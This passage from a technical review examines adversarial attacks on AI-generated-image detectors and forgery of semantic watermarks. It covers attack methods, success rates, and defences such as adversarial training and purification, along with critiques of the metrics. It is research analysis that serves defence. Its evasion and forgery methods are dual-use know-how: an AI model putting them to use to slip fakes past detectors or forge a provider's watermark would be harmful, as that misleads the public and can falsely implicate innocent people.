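| Convolutional network | 99% | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Convolutional network that keeps fine detail | 99% | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| CLIP, final features | 95% | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CLIP, intermediate features | 81% | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Convolutional network trained with reconstructed images | 91% | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
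| CLIP trained with reconstructed images | 89% | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Classifier of 9 × 9-pixel patches | 63% | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Eddoubi and colleagues give no accuracy after the attack for these detectors, because accuracy depends on a threshold that they had not calibrated for their pictures. The accuracy without an attack is also hard to interpret. One detector had an accuracy of 2% before retraining, but a fifth of the full collection is real, so a detector that called everything real would score 20%. The reported accuracies without an attack may therefore cover only generated pictures.

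The AUROC values are very low partly because the attack alters both kinds of picture, making real ones look generated and generated ones look real. Suppose a detector gives every real picture a score of 0.1 and every generated one 0.9, and the attack can shift a score by 0.5. If it alters both, the real pictures score 0.6 and the generated ones 0.4, so the AUROC is 0. If it alters only the generated pictures, they still score higher than the real ones and the AUROC stays at 1, even though a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would classify all of them as real. AUROC therefore doesn't show how often someone who only wants to evade the detector would succeed.

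RAID's "attack success rate" is the percentage fall in AUROC, not the share of pictures that fooled the detector. For the first row of the table, the rate at 16/255 is 73.5%.

Random noise of the same size reduced AUROC by only 10% to 16% on average, compared with 65% to 87% for the attack, so the choice of pixel changes matters much more than their size. The larger changes are still noticeable. The altered pictures' structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. Eddoubi and colleagues explicitly avoid calling the changes imperceptible.

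### Why the changes work on unseen detectors

An attack built on one detector works mainly on detectors with a similar design. At 16/255, changes built on the detector that uses CLIP's final features reduced the AUROC of the other two CLIP detectors to 0.03 and 0.06, but left two of the convolutional networks at 0.93. Changes built on a convolutional network showed the opposite pattern.

To attack several detectors at once, Eddoubi and colleagues maximised their average loss:

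maximise (1/M) Σₘ L(x + δ, y, θₘ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here M is the number of detectors and θₘ the weights of detector m. At each step, the attack moves each pixel in the direction that raises this average. Suppose darkening a pixel would raise the loss of five detectors by 1 each and lower the loss of a sixth by 3. Darkening would raise the average by (5 − 3)/6, so the attack darkens the pixel and exploits the weakness that the five detectors share. An unseen detector is more likely to have a shared weakness than one peculiar to a single detector.

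The table above makes this effect look stronger than it is, because removing one detector usually leaves a similar one among the other six. The best attack built on a single similar detector often worked better than the attack built on all six. Changes built on one convolutional network reduced another's score to 0.01, while the group attack reduced it only to 0.26. The advantage of the group attack is that the attacker doesn't have to know the target's design.

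Nine detectors that were not used to build RAID provide a better test. At 16/255, the scores of seven fell from 0.70–0.89 to 0.56–0.75, which made them much less useful but still better than chance. The other two fell much further, OmniAID from 0.78 to 0.15 and DDA from 0.93 to 0.34.

Eddoubi and colleagues also tested two commercial detectors on a small sample of 50 generated images. Sightengine detected 66% of them before the attack and none afterwards, while Hive's detection rate fell only from 60% to 44%.

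Ordinary image processing weakens the attack more for some detectors than for others. JPEG compression at a quality of 75 reduced the fall in AUROC at 16/255 from 87–98% to 45–67% for the CLIP detectors, but hardly changed it for the others. Shrinking the pictures to 64 × 64 pixels limited the fall to between 3% and 61%, but would be a crude defence because it discards most of the picture. The attack was not designed to withstand processing, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

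### Small changes to a picture that nobody needs to preserve

All of these attacks limit how far they change an original image, but someone making a fake doesn't need to preserve a particular image. The Pentagon picture would have worked just as well with different smoke or a different camera angle. Limiting pixel changes keeps the picture looking good, but it also rules out many simpler ways to evade a detector.

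The most obvious attack is to generate another picture. Sightengine missed 34% of the unaltered fakes in the RAID test. If each new picture independently had a 34% chance of passing, someone who made five would have an 87% chance of getting at least one past the detector (1 − 0.66⁵). The true chance may be lower, because a detector's misses could be concentrated in certain subjects or styles. The attacker would also have to find out which picture passed, for example by submitting each one to the same service.

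The limit makes more sense for false accusation, because someone who wants to discredit a real photograph has to start with that photograph, and the altered version must still look like it.

### Detectors that try to rebuild the picture

Reconstruction-based detectors use a generator's own autoencoder. A latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the image, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the result into pixels. Because the decoder produces every image the model generates, the autoencoder can usually compress and rebuild these images with little error, while a camera photograph loses more detail.

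AEROBLADE, a detector of this kind, computes

error(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

where E is the encoder, D is the decoder and d is a learned measure of visual difference. A low error suggests a generated picture. HFI subtracts the error of a blurred copy, because plain backgrounds are easy to rebuild whether or not they are real. RDD also compares the picture with a rotated copy. None of these detectors needs training, and a defender can cover a new generator by adding its autoencoder. With several autoencoders, the detector uses the lowest error.

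For instance, if three autoencoders rebuild a picture with errors of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.05 and the threshold is 0.04, the detector labels the picture as generated because the smallest error, 0.02, is below the threshold. To evade the detector, an attacker must raise that error above the threshold while keeping the other two above it.

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) presents two attacks on reconstruction-based detectors. One makes small pixel changes that move the picture's compressed version as far as possible from the original compressed version. The other directly maximises the difference between the picture and its reconstruction. Both attacks require an autoencoder but no access to the detector, and someone who made the picture with an open model already has the right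 autoencoder.

The attack was tested on 300 generated pictures from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, with 100 unaltered real photographs for comparison. AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below for all three detectors, AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD, at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255, no more than half the classic 8/255. The same altered pictures worked against all three. This is less surprising than transfer between two trained classifiers, because all three detectors rely on the reconstruction error that the attack raises. Attacks built on one autoencoder also worked when the detector used another, though usually less well.

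The direct attack was more effective, but its changes were easier to see. Light JPEG compression or blurring helped the detectors slightly by disturbing the attack. Stronger compression removed this benefit, partly because it made unaltered pictures harder to classify. A component of RDD that the main tests left out worked better as the pixel changes grew, because altered pictures no longer resembled the diffusion model's own output. The component helped much less against the direct attack.

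*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider group of detectors, including DIRE and LaRE². DIRE reconstructs an image by running the entire diffusion process backwards and forwards, then trains a classifier on the reconstruction error. LaRE² uses only a single noising step. With white-box access and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attacks reduced the accuracy of DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE to nearly 0% on images from four generators.

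When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator used to train the target detector, average detection accuracy was between 49% and 52%. Jiang and colleagues present this as successful evasion in a fully black-box setting, but they also found that the detectors had started labeling every image the same way, which always produces 50% accuracy on a test set that is half real. If that label is "real", every fake passes, but if it is "generated", no fake passes and every altered photograph is mislabeled. An attacker who can't predict which label the detector will settle on can therefore make it useless but can't reliably get a fake accepted.

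### Changing the content or generating it again

An attacker can also feed a generated picture back through a generator instead of adding noise, which produces the same scene with different low-level traces. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026) names this as one of the two main threats to a detector, alongside transferred pixel changes. Whether it helps the attacker depends on the detector. Passing a fake through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder should make it easier for the autoencoder to reconstruct, so a detector like AEROBLADE would probably catch it more easily. A real photograph passed through the autoencoder would look generated to such a detector for the same reason.

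*On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) studies a 2024 attack that changes the generator. The attacker trains the generator to make images that match a description, such as a smiling face, and also fool a substitute detector. The finished images contain no added noise. On a set of these images, three of seven recent detectors had an accuracy of 50% or less, three had between 55% and 66%, and the best, D³, had 81.9%.

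Shahjahan and colleagues compare these figures with much better results on other images, including 100% for a detector called FIRE. This comparison can't separate the effect of the attack from that of unfamiliar pictures. For D³, the attack may have had no effect, because its accuracy was 80.8% on StyleCLIP pictures made without an attack and 81.9% on the attacked StyleCLIP set. The results still show that these detectors are unreliable, but a detector that fails on any new kind of picture can be evaded without an attack.

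By one measure of image quality, RAID's altered pictures were more than three times as far from real photographs as those from the 2024 attack. Shahjahan and colleagues therefore consider added noise a smaller threat. Their conclusion would hold if people inspect the pictures closely, but it is weaker if an automatic detector decides alone.

### Forging a watermark

The provider of an image generator can also watermark its images as it generates them and check for the watermark later. This is more informative than looking for traces the generator leaves by accident, as long as nobody else can add the watermark.

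A removal attack changes a watermarked image so that the provider's detector no longer finds the watermark, while the image looks much the same. A forgery attack starts from an unmarked image, as *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) specifies, and makes the detector find a watermark the provider never added. *SynthID-Image* (2025), which describes Google's watermark, treats removal as a false negative and forgery as a false positive that attackers can use to blame someone else for incriminating content.

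Pictures from cameras and from generators that don't add watermarks also lack a watermark, so a missing one is not good evidence that a picture is real, even without removal attacks. Forgery undermines the stronger claim that a watermarked picture came from the provider. A forged watermark can make a genuine news photograph look synthetic or attribute a harmful picture to an innocent customer.

In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) forged semantic watermarks, which are patterns in the random noise a diffusion model starts from. To check a picture, the provider runs the denoising backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern. The paper tested two systems, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. Tree-Ring hides rings in the noise and can show only that a picture came from the provider. Gaussian Shading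 encodes a string of bits that also identifies the customer. Both depend on keeping the provider's model secret.

Müller and colleagues describe an attack that requires one watermarked picture from the victim and an unrelated public model. The attacker uses the model to roughly estimate the starting noise of the victim's picture, then either generates a new picture from that noise with a prompt of their own or adjusts an existing photograph until its estimated noise resembles that of the victim's picture. A rough estimate is enough because different diffusion models map pictures back to noise in similar ways.

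The table shows how often the provider's check found the forged watermark when the attacker used Stable Diffusion 2.1. There was one attempt for each new picture.

| Provider's model | New picture, Gaussian Shading | New picture, Tree-Ring | Existing photograph, Gaussian Shading | Existing photograph, Tree-Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 99.5% | 96.8% | 100% | 99% |
| PixArt-Σ | 93.4% | 87.5% | 96% | 84% |
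| FLUX.1 | 65.6% | 12.8% | 95% | 23% |

The Gaussian Shading results are more serious than the Tree-Ring results. The provider's threshold would accept only about one in a million unmarked pictures, and whenever the check found the mark, it also identified Alice among 100,000 customers. Tree-Ring's threshold accepts 1% of unmarked pictures, so the 12.8% rate on FLUX.1 is a modest effect. That rate rose to 35% with three prompts to choose from.

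Forging a mark on an existing photograph noticeably changes it, especially small faces and text. The attacker can protect those regions and paste the original pixels back. This problem doesn't arise for new pictures.

A stricter threshold would not help the provider much. Compression and noise degrade genuine watermarks about as much as forgery distorts fake ones, so a threshold strict enough to reject the forgeries would also reject many of the provider's own images after people had shared them online.

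The underlying weakness is that the mark belongs to the noise and is unrelated to what the picture shows (*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, 2025). *SemBind* (2026) therefore ties the mark to the picture's meaning, so that a mark taken from Alice's diving cat should not be valid on a picture of the moon landing. *Reject and Report* (2026) takes the same approach and adds an alert for attempted forgeries. The method has to accept compressed and resized copies while rejecting both of Müller and colleagues' attacks. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) gives some grounds for optimism by deriving a minimum distortion that a forger without the provider's model can't avoid.

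Providers can also add a watermark after generating the picture, as Google does with SynthID. Müller and colleagues did not test this type, but *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) introduced an attack on it that also needs only one marked picture, so forgery is not limited to semantic watermarks.

### What defences recover

Training a detector on attacked pictures works well when the test pictures resemble the training pictures. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*, trained detectors on five collections of real and generated faces. The attack reduced two ordinary classifiers, a ResNet and a vision transformer, to 0% accuracy. After training on attacked faces, they correctly classified 71% to nearly 100% of attacked pictures from the same collections.

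The benefit was much less reliable on unfamiliar faces. The next table shows accuracy after training on one collection of real faces and one of generated faces, then testing on two others. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and SDFace contains faces generated by Stable Diffusion.

| Detector and training | CelebA, no attack | CelebA, attacked | SDFace, no attack | SDFace, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
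| ResNet, ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | 86.9% | 0% |
| ResNet, attacked pictures | 1.6% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 64.5% |
| Vision transformer, ordinary | 79.8% | 0% | 97.6% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, attacked pictures | 23.6% | 2.2% | 53.8% | 9.3% |
| DIRE, ordinary | 91.8% | 0.8% | 92.8% | 78.7% |
| DIRE, attacked pictures | 72.1% | 28.0% | 81.3% | 41.1% |

The ResNet correctly labelled 64.5% of attacked SDFace pictures as generated, but it also gave that label to more than 98% of unaltered celebrity photographs. Its improvement at detecting fakes came largely from a bias towards labelling pictures as generated, which a test on generated pictures alone would have missed.

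Results on pictures other than faces are harder to trust. Sun and colleagues found that training a detector on attacked pictures could make it give the same answer for every picture. In their table for non-face pictures, all four of the ResNet's figures on the Artifact dataset are identical to its figures on a face dataset elsewhere in the paper, which suggests a copying error.

Sun and colleagues' DIRE results also conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues, who reduced DIRE's accuracy to nearly 0% and found that training on attacked pictures left it between 0% and 3.4%. The results probably differ because Sun and colleagues' published procedure calculates the pixel changes without accounting for DIRE's reconstruction step, while Jiang and colleagues attacked the whole process. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, DIRE was 57.0% accurate on unaltered pictures and 99.4% accurate on attacked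 ones, which would be very odd if the attack had targeted DIRE.

LaRE² gained more from the training. Its accuracy under attack rose to 90.3% on FLUX images, but only to between 23.1% and 38.5% on images from three other generators. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the detector's signal the pixel changes cover. For DIRE, the changes were nearly as large as the signal.

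Purifying images with a diffusion model mostly fails to protect these detectors, though it helped some object classifiers. It left accuracy on attacked images near 50% in most of Jiang and colleagues' tests, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered images to between 51.1% and 62.8%. The detector relies on faint differences between real and generated images, and purification removes those differences by making every image partly generated.

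Shahjahan and colleagues instead combined several kinds of evidence by extending D³, a detector that compares each picture with a shuffled copy of it. They rotated the shuffled pieces at random and added two kinds of evidence: the noise left after removing the picture's content, and the frequency patterns in its features. Accuracy on the attacked pictures rose from 81.9% to 97.15%, without any attacked pictures in training. However, part of the gain could come from familiarity, because the new version had trained on ordinary pictures from StyleCLIP, the system the attackers used, while the original D³ apparently had not.

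On RAID, which was less familiar, the combined detector's average precision rose only from 0.857 to 0.8725. Shahjahan and colleagues also made a preliminary attack on another detector that they had improved with the same frequency statistics. They made fakes imitate the statistics of real photographs, which reduced the share of fakes the detector caught by about 30%.
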